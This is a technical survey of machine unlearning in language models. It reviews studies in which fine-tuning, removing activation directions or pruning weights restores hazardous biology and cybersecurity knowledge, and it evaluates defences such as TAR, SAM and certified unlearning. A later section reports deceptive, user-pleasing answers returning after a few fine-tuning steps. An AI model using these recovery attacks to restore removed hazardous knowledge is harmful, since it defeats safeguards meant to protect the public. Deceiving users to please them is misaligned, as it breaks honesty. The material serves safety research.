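The attacker in Deeb and Roger's test has hundreds of facts from the forget set. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues tried much smaller amounts of data, including text from the retain set. They compared RMU and NPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard safety-training method that they used to make the model refuse hazardous questions. The original model, Zephyr 7B, scored 64.4% on WMDP-bio.

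| Method | Before the attack | After 10 retain-set examples | After 5 forget-set examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 62.4% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 47.4% |
| DPO (refusal) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 57.3% |

Ten examples, each used three times, amount to 30 small updates. For RMU, these restored correct answers to about 400 of the 1,273 questions, far more facts than the model could have learned from ten passages of general biology. Scores on MMLU fell by less than two points. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models recovered fully. NPO resisted small attacks best, but it had also reduced the model's general ability more than RMU had.

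Łucki and colleagues call the ten examples unrelated to the hazardous knowledge. The facts in them were unrelated, but the text was about biology, and for NPO and DPO the researchers had turned it into multiple-choice questions like those on the test.

Multiple-choice accuracy is also an indirect measure of generation probability. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* measures it more directly by testing free-form answers. For hazardous biology and cybersecurity, the fine-tuning data consisted of general paragraphs based on public articles, with no direct answers to the test questions. A GPT-4 judge rated answers to 70 questions from 1 to 10, and the original Zephyr model averaged 5.92. In one set of runs, gradient ascent lowered this to 1.67 and fine-tuning raised it to 5.2; for NPO the scores were 1 and 5.08. Some of the gain may be restored fluency, because the judge rated relevance and usefulness,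 and unlearned models often write gibberish.

The paper's experiment with a Harry Potter novel avoids that problem. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B to memorize an excerpt, then made it unlearn the excerpt by gradient ascent or another method. They fine-tuned it on general facts that GPT-4 wrote about the main characters and prompted it to continue 15 passages from the excerpt. Its continuations moved much closer to the original text, and some reproduced it word for word, which the model could not have learned to do from facts about the characters.

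With RMU, by contrast, fine-tuning easily restored multiple-choice accuracy, but the researchers could not get the model to complete sentences from the forgotten text. A recovered test score therefore does not prove that the same attack will also make the model write out the content.

### A direct comparison with retraining

None of these language-model experiments includes a large model retrained without the forget set. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made that comparison in *From Dormant to Deleted*, which was practical because they used small image classifiers. Their main dataset was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. The forget set was 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. They chose unusual ones because a classifier recognizes typical airplanes even without training on those particular pictures.

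The retrained reference classified just under 50% of the forgotten images correctly, and several unlearning methods brought the original model down to about the same level. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models for ten passes on the retained images alone. The reference's accuracy on the forgotten images did not change, but that of several unlearned models rose to nearly 100%. The same happened when the forgotten images came from all ten classes, where the reference's initial accuracy was much lower.

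The reference received the same fine-tuning, so the new data cannot explain the gain. The effect was slightly weaker when the researchers used test images instead of the retained ones, so part of it depends on training again on familiar examples. However, the retained images make up 99% of the original training data, and few people who fine-tune a language model could obtain anything comparable.

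### Suppressed knowledge that is still in the model

One explanation for these results is that unlearning leaves the knowledge in place and adds something that keeps the model from using it. The best evidence comes from attacks that involve no training. Łucki and colleagues studied a model unlearned with RMU and found a direction in its activations that was associated with unlearning. Removing that direction, without changing the weights, raised accuracy on WMDP-bio from 29.9% to 64.7%, as high as before unlearning. Finding the direction this way required the original model, but an attack that didn't use the original model still reached 54.6%. Deleting 0.9% of the RMU model's weights raised accuracy to 54.0%. Both attacks worked less well on models unlearned with NPO.

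*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* shows on a toy problem how a suppressed association can return. Llama 2 7B memorized lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly, and then unlearned them until it never produced the pair. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the lists cut off just after "Anthony", so the fine-tuning text never included "Mark" after "Anthony". The probability of "Mark" after "Anthony" still rose. When the original lists contained the pair seven times, the model produced it in 8% of tests after 7 fine-tuning steps, 48% after 12 and 100% after 17. With three repetitions, the rate was only 23% after 17 steps, and with one repetition it stayed at zero.

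Unlearning had lowered the probability of each name without breaking the link between them, so training that restored the first name also restored the second. The stronger the link was in the original data, the less training this took.

### Similar sentences and aligned gradients

For fine-tuning to restore a fact, its updates have to push the weights in a direction that also makes the fact more likely. Let $L_r$ be the loss on the fine-tuning data and $L_f$ the loss on the forgotten text. A small step with learning rate $\eta$ on the fine-tuning data changes the forgotten text's loss by approximately

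$$\Delta L_f\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_r\cdot\nabla L_f.$$

If the loss gradients for the fine-tuning text and the forgotten text point in similar directions, fine-tuning raises the probability of the forgotten text. This can happen even when the two texts have no facts in common.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning*, published in February 2026, argues that sentence structure is the main source of this similarity. In an earlier benchmark, fine-tuning data restored more when their topic was closer to the forgotten content, but most of this advantage disappeared when the new study used the same number of training steps for every dataset and compared the best results. The earlier benchmark had used a fixed number of passes, so larger datasets received more updates. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as text about Harry Potter.

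The study's main experiment separates topic from structure. A version of Llama 2 7B unlearned ten of TOFU's invented authors, and the test was whether it could still give their full names. One fine-tuning set asked other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test. To measure similarity of form, the study counts the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another and compares that number with the length of the longer sentence:

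$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}.$$

Questions about the same authors scored 0.23 on average, and name questions about different authors scored 0.45. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on questions about the same authors restored none of the names, even though these questions contained them. Training on name questions about different authors restored forgotten names within a few updates. The gradients of these name questions were also much closer to those of the test questions, with all three unlearning methods the study tried.

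The wording of the answers helps to explain why. Each one combines a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", with a name. Unlearning raised the loss on the stock phrase more than on the name, probably because the phrase recurs in many answers and so receives many similar updates. When the model is fine-tuned on other authors, it relearns the phrase, and the name then follows, much as "Mark" followed "Anthony".

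This suggests rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning, so that there is no common phrase for the updates to target. With rewording, the loss on phrases and names rose about equally. After 50 unlearning steps, fine-tuning on the name questions no longer restored anything, and the model kept more of its knowledge about the other authors. But rewording also halved the similarity between the forget set and those name questions. An attacker who varied the wording of the fine-tuning data might do better.

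Structure is probably only part of the explanation. TOFU's questions are unusually uniform, and models learn its facts through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger's birthday result suggests that unlearning works differently on facts learned this way. For hazardous biology and cybersecurity, the study's evidence that structure matters is a correlation across datasets whose similarity scores range only from 0.18 to 0.22.

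### Forgetting that damages other abilities

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, give a broader explanation. A method that unlearns that Paris is the capital of France can make "Paris" less likely by weakening that fact, but also by weakening the model's grasp of the word "capital" or its tendency to answer after "is". They compared the weight updates for different facts and estimated that unlearning the Paris fact disrupts "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as the Paris fact itself. Later training on any text that needs this general knowledge will repair it, which also brings back the forgotten fact.

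To test this, they ran unlearning 50 times and followed each run with the same fine-tuning attack. They split each run at the point where the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. The attack usually reversed the forgetting that happened after the split, but it never raised accuracy above its level at the split.

Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, as the highest value for which the pattern held, so it is less precise than it looks and might differ for another model, dataset or attack. They use the finding to explain why Deeb and Roger saw so much recovery after allowing 5% damage. The comparison is loose because Deeb and Roger's limit applied to accuracy on the retain set, while Sondej and Yang's applies to loss.

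Their own method, CIR, tests the idea better. Before each update, it removes the components common to many training texts, leaving those specific to the fact. They stopped it once the loss on ordinary Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, then retrained the model for 100 passes on other questions from the same field. On hazardous biology, CIR's reduction in accuracy after this retraining was 80 times that of the best competing method, which they had allowed to do 30 times as much damage. Accuracy can fall by at most 100 points, so the competing method's lasting reduction must have been 1.25 points or less, and almost any lasting reduction would be large by comparison. On cybersecurity questions, letting CIR do more damage, up to 1%, added very little lasting forgetting, as their explanation predicts.

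The image experiments seem to show the opposite, that methods that did more damage lasted longer. Siddiqui and colleagues found that unlearned models resisted relearning better when their weights had moved farther from the original model's, and the most resistant models had the lowest accuracy on new images. The results may differ because these methods had already trained the models for 100 passes with the retained images, so such training could not easily repair any damage that remained, whereas Sondej and Yang stopped as soon as damage appeared. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the difference may instead be that small image classifiers store unusual pictures differently from how language models store facts.

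### Consequences for the fine-tuning class

The bound can fail even when $F$ excludes the forbidden content. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, $F$ could contain only training on the retained images, and the retrained reference would stay near 50% accuracy. An unlearned model that starts at the same level and climbs to almost 100% violates any accuracy ceiling between those values. It also violates the relative bound unless $\Delta$ is about 0.5, which would make the guarantee nearly useless. For Deeb and Roger's random birthdays, by contrast, models unlearned with gradient difference or training on incorrect answers ended within about four points of a model that had never learned the birthdays. That result is an average over facts under one attack, so it does not prove a bound for every prompt.

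Filtering the fine-tuning data by topic would not be enough either. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model could reject every request that mentions the ten forgotten authors and still accept questions about other authors' names. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* warns that filtering by sentence structure instead would turn away many legitimate customers. If the model is open-weight, users can fine-tune it on data that no company has filtered.

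The limit $g$ on how much one step can raise $\log p$ must therefore also cover harmless data. To first order, a step on such data raises $\log p$ by $\eta\,\nabla L_r\cdot\nabla L_f$, so a proof needs an upper limit on this product for every dataset in $F$. The product can also grow during training, because suppressed knowledge can become easier to restore as the suppression weakens. In the name experiment, the pair went from 8% to 100% in ten steps.

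## Methods trained to withstand fine-tuning

Most unlearning methods adjust the weights without accounting for later fine-tuning. A developer can instead fine-tune the model during unlearning, measure how much of the removed knowledge returns, and change the weights so that less returns after further fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduces such a method, called TAR (tampering attack resistance). It assumes an attacker who has the weights and can fine-tune them for about 500 steps, but cannot afford a large fraction of the original training cost.

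### TAR's inner and outer loops

TAR starts with ordinary unlearning, by a method similar to RMU. This alone lowers accuracy on WMDP-bio to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raise it again to 61.6% on average. The second stage consists of 750 rounds, the outer loop. In each round, the developer:

1. fine-tunes the current weights $\theta$ for 64 steps as an attacker would, usually on hazardous text (the inner loop);
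2. measures a loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ at points along the way, on hazardous text that the simulated attacker did not use, and computes its gradients;
3. returns to $\theta$ and applies those gradients there, together with a gradient that preserves performance on the retain set.

The full objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{A\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(A(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

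where $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ is the set of simulated attacks. For biology it has six members: three choices of data, each at learning rates of $2\times10^{-5}$ and $4\times10^{-5}$.

An exact gradient would have to account for how a change in $\theta$ alters all 64 steps of the attack, which takes too much computation for a model with billions of weights. TAR instead assumes that the attack adds a fixed shift to the weights, so that moving $\theta$ moves the attacked weights by the same amount. It also reduces computation by using a single 64-step run in place of many shorter attacks.

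The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ matters a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues made the obvious choice, maximizing the attacker's own loss, that loss rose sharply for the first few simulated steps and then quickly fell. The attacker started from a worse position but still recovered fast, much as in the one-weight model, where a lower starting probability added only two steps.

They had more success with entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. For Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the maximum entropy is $\ln 128{,}256\approx 11.76$. Training for high entropy after the attack kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated run. In one real attack of 1,000 steps, the loss never fell below 7, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 1,100 for each correct token. Under the same attack, a model unlearned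 with an older method could answer the questions again after fewer than 20 steps.

### Resistance over hundreds of steps

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biology version of TAR on Llama 3 8B Instruct with 26 attacks of 500 steps each. The attacks varied the data, optimizer, learning rate, batch size and trainable parameters. WMDP-bio accuracy was 70.5% before unlearning and 28.1% after TAR. The attacks raised it to 35.2% on average, compared with 64.9% for RMU. On chemistry and cybersecurity questions, TAR's averages after the attacks were 27.1% and 28.6%.

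An average can hide successful attacks. If four of the 26 had restored the biology knowledge completely and the other 22 had restored almost none of it, the average would still be 35.2%. The researchers report weaker resistance to some attacks, particularly those that train a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

An earlier version of TAR failed against attacks that combined training on harmless and hazardous data, which raised accuracy to 58.7%. After the researchers added a 64-step attack of this kind to the simulations, 500-step attacks reached only 29.7%. This shows that the method can generalize to much longer attacks than it simulates, but the researchers had to know about the weakness before they could train against it.

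The first release of the paper overstated how long the resistance lasts, because a software bug made the test attacks use data in orders that had already appeared during TAR training. With new orders, the resistance was consistent across runs for 500 steps but varied between runs by step 1,000.

### The cost to the developer and to users

With one simulated attack per round, 750 rounds of 64 steps require 48,000 fine-tuning steps, 96 times as many as the 500-step attack the training is meant to stop. The researchers used eight 80 GB A100 GPUs. Models resisted fine-tuning for longer as the simulated attacks increased from 8 to 16, 32 and 64 steps, so a developer who wants a model to withstand longer attacks has to run longer simulations.

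TAR also lowered accuracy on MMLU questions outside the hazardous subject, by 10.6 points on average across the three domains and by 12.6 points for biology. Reducing the weight $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ from 4 to 1 recovered most of the loss for biology, but average accuracy on the hazardous subject after the attacks rose from 35.2% to 39.9%.

The protected model can still learn some harmless subjects. Fine-tuning on economics texts raised its accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while WMDP-bio accuracy rose by only two points. However, the learning rate was a tenth of the lowest one used in the simulated attacks. Users whose data happen to include hazardous biology may end up with a poor model, because attacks that fail to restore the knowledge also leave general accuracy low.

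### Replacing the simulated attack with one step

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, use a cheaper method based on sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a technique originally meant to help models perform well on new data. Instead of simulating an attacker's training run, they look for the most damaging small change $\delta$ to the weights:

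$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho}\ \ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta).$$

Here $\ell_f$ is the forget loss, which is low when the model has forgotten, and $\ell_r$ is the retain loss. Within a small enough radius $\rho$, the forget loss is roughly linear, so the worst change points along its gradient:

$$\delta^*=\rho\,\frac{\nabla\ell_f(\theta)}{\|\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\|_2}.$$

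Substituting this back gives approximately $\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\|\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\|_2$. The second term penalizes large gradients, so training favours regions where the forget loss is flat and a small change to the weights undoes little of the unlearning. Each update needs one extra gradient calculation, whereas TAR simulates 64 steps.

Among several unlearning methods combined with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), negative preference optimization (NPO) gave the best results. The table shows Zephyr 7B's accuracy on WMDP-bio after one pass of fine-tuning on a few examples from the forget set.

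| Method | Before the attack | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% |

SAM clearly slowed recovery, but fine-tuning on 40 examples still undid much of the unlearning. SAM also slowed recovery when the fine-tuning data was unrelated, such as news articles and arithmetic problems. It lowered the MMLU score by two points, on top of the drop NPO had already caused.

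The radius $\rho$ was 0.01, much smaller than a typical fine-tuning step. The first step of Adam, a common optimizer, changes every trained weight by about the learning rate. In a model with seven billion weights, a first step at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ therefore has a length of about $10^{-5}\times\sqrt{7\times10^9}\approx0.84$, or 84 times the radius. Any protection beyond that step depends on the flatness extending much farther than the training required. Raising the radius to 0.1 did not solve this, because the perturbations then interfered with unlearning.

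### The same attack at different learning rates

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (February 2026) compared these defences under one attack in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They fine-tuned each model at several learning rates and counted the steps until its WMDP-bio accuracy passed 60%, up to a limit of 510. Most rows use Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The filtered model is a separate one whose developers removed hazardous biology from its training data. The figures are averages over three runs, and percentages in brackets give the final accuracy of models that did not reach 60%.

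| Model | Starting accuracy | Steps at $10^{-6}$ | Steps at $5\times10^{-6}$ | Steps at $10^{-5}$ | Steps at $3\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9% | over 510 (55.8%) | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | 28.2% | over 510 (50.6%) | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO with SAM | 27.5% | over 510 (45.6%) | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | over 510 (44.4%) | 223 | 70 | 50 |
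| TAR | 29.0% | over 510 (30.7%) | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered | 40.8% | not tested | not tested | over 510 (47.6%) | 126 |

TAR's resistance depends on the learning rate, which the attacker chooses. At $10^{-6}$, accuracy is still down near 31% after 510 steps, but at $10^{-5}$ TAR lasts only 66 steps, 46 more than the untreated model and about the same as GradDiff, which involves no simulated attacks. Adding SAM to NPO makes it last 3 to 17 steps longer at the three higher rates.

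Even the result at $10^{-6}$ may be partly due to the 510-step limit. TAR crossed 60% after 126 steps at $5\times10^{-6}$, 76 at $8\times10^{-6}$ and 66 at $10^{-5}$. The product of steps and learning rate is nearly the same in each case, between $6.1\times10^{-4}$ and $6.6\times10^{-4}$. The run at $10^{-6}$ stopped when this product was $5.1\times10^{-4}$, so it may have ended shortly before the knowledge returned. But RMU and NPO recover more slowly at $10^{-6}$ than this pattern would imply, so only a longer run could show whether the step limit affected TAR's result.

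The models start at different accuracies, so close comparisons between rows are unreliable. The untreated model needs to gain only 12 points to reach 60%, while TAR needs 31, which exaggerates the benefit of every treatment. The filtered model is at a disadvantage against TAR because it starts almost 12 points higher, yet it still takes nearly twice as long at $3\times10^{-5}$. Rosati and colleagues left out the two lowest learning rates for the filtered model because its unfiltered counterpart does not learn effectively below $10^{-5}$.

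TAR's failure at $3\times10^{-5}$ is surprising, because that rate lies between the two learning rates used in its simulations. However, the two papers' evaluations were not equivalent. They used different versions of Llama, and the untreated models scored 48.2% in one and 70.5% in the other. The failures at $5\times10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ are easier to explain, because Tamirisa and colleagues had tested $2\times10^{-6}$, $2\times10^{-5}$ and $4\times10^{-5}$, but nothing between the first two.

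Changing the optimizer also helps the attacker. Rosati and colleagues found earlier defences very easy to undo with optimizers that adapt their steps to the curvature of the loss. Their own defence changes the weights so that fine-tuning becomes unstable.

### Resistance without simulated attacks

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, report strong resistance to retraining from JensUn, a method that simulates no attacks. JensUn trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions about the forgotten facts and to keep its original output probabilities on the retain set. Both parts of the loss use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

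This choice makes the start of unlearning gentler. Suppose the model gives the next token of "No idea" probability $q$. With the more common Kullback-Leibler divergence, the size of the gradient at the model's output is $2(1-q)$; with Jensen-Shannon, it is

$$q(1-q)\ln\frac{1+q}{q}.$$

At $q=0.001$, these are about 2.0 and 0.007. The small initial gradient avoids a sudden change that would damage the model's other abilities, so JensUn can train for longer.

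Longer unlearning made Llama 3.2 3B more resistant to fine-tuning. The researchers tested the model on 100 questions about five historical topics, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars. They counted a question as remembered if any of its paraphrases produced the right answer, which is closer to testing every prompt than taking an average would be. Accuracy fell from 76% to 0% after 200 unlearning steps, but fine-tuning on related facts from the retain set raised it to 23%. After 400 unlearning steps, the same fine-tuning raised accuracy to only 3%.

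They also tried a stronger attack, which trained the model on all the forgotten questions from two topics and tested it on the other three. The model answered 3 of the 60 held-out questions after 200 relearning steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. The final rate of 15% is far lower than for most methods in tests of this kind, but with only 60 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 26%.

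This figure is hard to compare directly with TAR's because the reported attacks all used one learning rate, $10^{-5}$, and the facts were obscure history. The benchmark may also be easier to defend, because fine-tuning on unrelated facts raised RMU's accuracy only from 12% to 14%, whereas RMU's protection fails quickly under fine-tuning on hazardous biology. Accuracy for NPO with SAM rose from 15% to 58%, but Singh and colleagues say they could not get that method to work properly on their data.

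### Changing the less prominent directions

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, studied why forgotten knowledge returns so easily. They split a model's internal activations into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes along the minor directions were more likely to last.

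A simplified model of training, which treats the network as nearly linear around its current weights, predicts the same pattern. If the activations have variance $\sigma_k^2$ along direction $k$, the fraction of the change reversed after $T$ relearning steps is roughly

$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2T},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. If an attacker reverses 90% of the change along one direction in 23 steps, a direction with a hundredth of the variance would take 2,300.

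Their method therefore removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's retraining attack. Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.6% on cybersecurity questions before unlearning. Adding the method to RMU alone barely helped, lowering accuracy after relearning from 54.6% to 53.9%.

The best result combined the new method with CIR, which strips shared components out of each update, and with a loss that pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values. Accuracy after relearning was 31.6%, compared with 37.2% without the new method and 55.8% without either the new method or CIR. MMLU accuracy stayed within half a point of the original. CIR accounts for most of the improvement, but using the minor directions lowered accuracy by a further 5.6 points.

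The formula estimates the speed of one kind of attack and sets no lower limit on recovery time, so it does not give a certificate. It also assumes that the relearning data vary along the same dominant directions as the forgotten text. An attacker could choose other data, or an optimizer that takes larger steps in directions where the gradient is small.

### Holding at ten examples and failing at 25

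*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, September 2026) shows that protection can end abruptly. The experiment targeted the tendency of some models to affirm a user's false belief when instructed to please the user, even though they have the correct information. In the version relevant here, Tang and Khanna trained the models to respond under such instructions as they would without them.

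On the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B, this reduced the share of held-out questions with a deceptive answer from 71.1% to 1.1%. Ten fine-tuning steps on deceptive examples, one example per step, raised it back to 65.2%. Hardening the model with a TAR-style term that simulated 16 steps of the attack took about ten times as much compute per training step, but the rate after the same ten examples was then 4.0%.

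The protection had failed by 25 examples. Tripling the learning rate also defeated it and restored a rate of 72.9%. As a side effect, the hardened model's written reasoning mentioned the user in only 7% of cases, down from 34% without hardening and almost 100% originally. Deceptive behaviour may return differently from facts, so the exact numbers may not carry over to hazardous knowledge. More generally, research from May 2026 found that defences of this kind erode under continued training.

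### From sampled attacks to every attack

The strict bound has to hold for every procedure $A$ in the fine-tuning class $F$. TAR lowers an average over a handful of simulated attacks,

$$\mathbb{E}_{A\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(A(\theta))\big],$$

whereas the bound limits the worst case,

$$\sup_{A\in F}\,P\big(C\mid x,A(\theta)\big).$$

Even if a model resists every fine-tuning attack in a sample, an attack outside the sample can still succeed. High entropy on a sample of hazardous text also does not rule out a high probability of a particular forbidden output on some prompt.

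More testing narrows the gap only if attackers choose their attacks at random, which they have no reason to do. Suppose a developer drew 26 attacks at random from $F$ and all of them failed. The Clopper-Pearson bound would then show, with 95% confidence, that at most 11% of the attacks in $F$ succeed. But an attacker can keep trying different attacks until one succeeds.

The SAM objective is closer in form to what the bound requires, because it contains a maximum over all weight changes within the radius. If that maximum were computed exactly, it would cover every attack that stays within the radius, whatever its data or optimizer. But Fan and colleagues estimate it with a linear approximation and do not prove how large the error can be.

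A proof based on tested attacks would also need to bound how much the outcome can change between one tested attack and the next. A fine enough grid of learning rates could then cover all the rates in between. For TAR, the gap between learning rates of $10^{-6}$ and $5\times10^{-6}$ was already too wide.

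## Guarantees measured against a model retrained without the data

Certified unlearning methods come with a proof that the released weights are statistically hard to tell apart from those of a reference model retrained without the data. Because all fine-tuning starts from the released weights, the guarantee covers every fine-tuning procedure, including those nobody has tried. But it only limits how much more likely the released model can be than the reference to generate the removed data after the same fine-tuning. For deep networks, the proofs have also required so much added noise that little of the original model remains.

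### The definition

Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*, trace the idea to the appendix of a 2019 paper about deleting data from clustering models. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, turned it into the definition that later work builds on. Training involves random choices, so the weights after unlearning, $\theta_u$, and the weights of the reference, $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, are both random draws. They are $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-indistinguishable if, for every set $W$ of possible weights,

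$$P(\theta_u\in W)\le e^{\varepsilon}P(\theta_{\text{ref}}\in W)+\delta,$$

and the same holds with $\theta_u$ and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ swapped. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two distributions are identical. Otherwise the probabilities may differ by a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, which is about 1.1 for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 2.7 for $\varepsilon=1$, plus a small extra amount $\delta$.

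An unlearned model's weights can be close to those of the retrained model and still show that a deleted example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which each training example affects only its own weight, which is exactly zero if the example was absent and nonzero otherwise. If an unlearning method shrinks that weight to 0.001, the result is close to the retrained model, but anyone who sees the weight can tell that the example was there. Certified methods therefore add enough random noise that any remaining trace could plausibly be noise.

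Papers use different reference models. Guo and colleagues use an ordinary retrained model. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* mainly uses a retrained model that has gone through the same unlearning procedure, including the noise. Neither version of the definition guarantees a useful model. Mu and Klabjan (2024) point out in *Rewind-to-Delete* that training and unlearning algorithms that both output random weights would satisfy the definition.

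### From the released weights to the fine-tuned model

For a fine-tuning procedure $A$ and a prompt $x$, let $q(\theta)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces forbidden content after $A$. The weights for which $q(\theta)>s$ form a set, so the definition applies to them. The average of a quantity between 0 and 1 equals the integral of its probability of exceeding $s$, which gives

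$$\mathbb{E}[q(\theta_u)]=\int_0^1 P(q(\theta_u)>s)\,ds\le\int_0^1\big(e^\varepsilon P(q(\theta_{\text{ref}})>s)+\delta\big)\,ds=e^\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[q(\theta_{\text{ref}})]+\delta.$$

The forbidden output's probability after unlearning and fine-tuning is at most $e^\varepsilon$ times its probability after fine-tuning the reference model in the same way, plus $\delta$. This follows from the post-processing rule, by which no calculation on two indistinguishable quantities can make them easier to distinguish. The bound holds for any optimizer, learning rate, fine-tuning data and number of steps, and also covers pruning and quantization.

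The guarantee assumes that the attacker learns about the original model only through the unlearned model's released weights. If an earlier version is still online, or if the developer publishes the random seed used to generate the noise, an attacker can combine that information with the released weights, and the bound no longer applies.

Suppose the reference produces the forbidden output with probability $10^{-6}$ after fine-tuning, and $\delta=10^{-5}$.

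| $\varepsilon$ | $e^\varepsilon$ | Bound for the released model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | $1.1\times10^{-5}$ |
| 1 | 2.7 | $1.27\times10^{-5}$ |
| 5 | 148 | $1.6\times10^{-4}$ |
| 10 | 22,026 | 2.2% |

At $\varepsilon=1$, nearly four-fifths of the bound comes from $\delta$. Reducing $\delta$ requires relatively little extra noise, because the required noise usually grows only with $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$. Reducing it from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-12}$ takes about 1.5 times as much noise. The noise grows much faster as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$.

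These bounds are averages over all the models that training and unlearning might have produced, but the developer releases only one. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average $a$ exceeds $t$ with probability at most $a/t$. At $\varepsilon=1$, at most 1.3% of possible releases can have a generation probability above $10^{-3}$. Applying Markov's inequality to the reference models first, and then the unlearning guarantee, gives a tighter limit. At most 0.1% of reference models exceed $10^{-3}$, so at most $2.7\times0.1\%+0.001\%$, or 0.27%, of releases do. If no reference model exceeds it, the limit falls to $\delta$, or one release in 100,000. Everyone who downloads the model gets the same weights, so a release that exceeds the threshold does so for all of them.

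The definition can also cover the worst case. Let $W$ contain all weights from which some procedure in the fine-tuning class $F$ can raise the generation probability above the safety threshold $\tau$ on some prompt in $X$. If the reference model's weights fall in $W$ with probability $\beta_0$, the released model's weights do so with probability at most $e^\varepsilon\beta_0+\delta$. For $\beta_0=10^{-4}$, that is about 0.03%. This strict bound covers every procedure in $F$ and every prompt in $X$ at once, which testing individual attacks cannot establish. It still has to be shown that $\beta_0$ is small.

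The same rule applies to recovery time. If one in a thousand reference models relearns the content within 100 steps, then at $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$ at most about 2.7 in a thousand released models do.

### What the reference already knows and can learn

The bound holds even if the attacker fine-tunes on the forget set itself, but like any relative bound, it rises as the reference model learns the content. Once the reference model's probability of generating the content reaches 0.9, the bound offers no useful protection. Certified unlearning removes the attacker's head start from the original training, but the attacker can still teach the model the content from scratch.

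The retain set may also contain the knowledge that unlearning is meant to remove. The definition concerns particular training examples, so deleting one copy of a laboratory protocol does little to remove that knowledge if another document paraphrases it. The filtered model that Rosati and colleagues tested, for example, scored 40.8% on WMDP-bio before any attack.

If that model were the reference, the first inequality at $\varepsilon=1$ would allow an accuracy of $2.7\times40.8\%$, which is over 100%. The swapped inequality, applied to wrong answers, would limit accuracy to 78%. Even $\varepsilon=0.1$ would allow 45%. Guaranteeing a low absolute probability therefore requires a reference model whose own probability is low, which the certificate does not provide.

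Finding out how the reference model would behave normally requires training it. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) offers a possible shortcut. During the original training, the method computes a compact summary of how the result depends on each example, which it later uses to predict how a model trained without chosen examples would behave. Under an assumption about how smoothly training responds to changes in the data, this multiplies the computation by roughly one over the square of the allowed error. Predicting a probability to within $10^{-6}$ would take about $10^{12}$ times as much computation as ordinary training, and predicting its logarithm to within 0.1 would take at least a hundred times as much. Gunn's only experiments used microgpt, a tiny model trained on a list of names.

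### Proofs for simple models

Guo and colleagues prove their guarantee for linear models with a convex loss, which is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Removing an example moves that point slightly. A Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss, moves the model's parameters close to the new lowest point without retraining. The remaining error shrinks as the dataset grows, and the developer hides it by adding a random term to the loss during the original training. The errors from successive removals add up, and once their total exceeds a fixed budget, the developer has to retrain.

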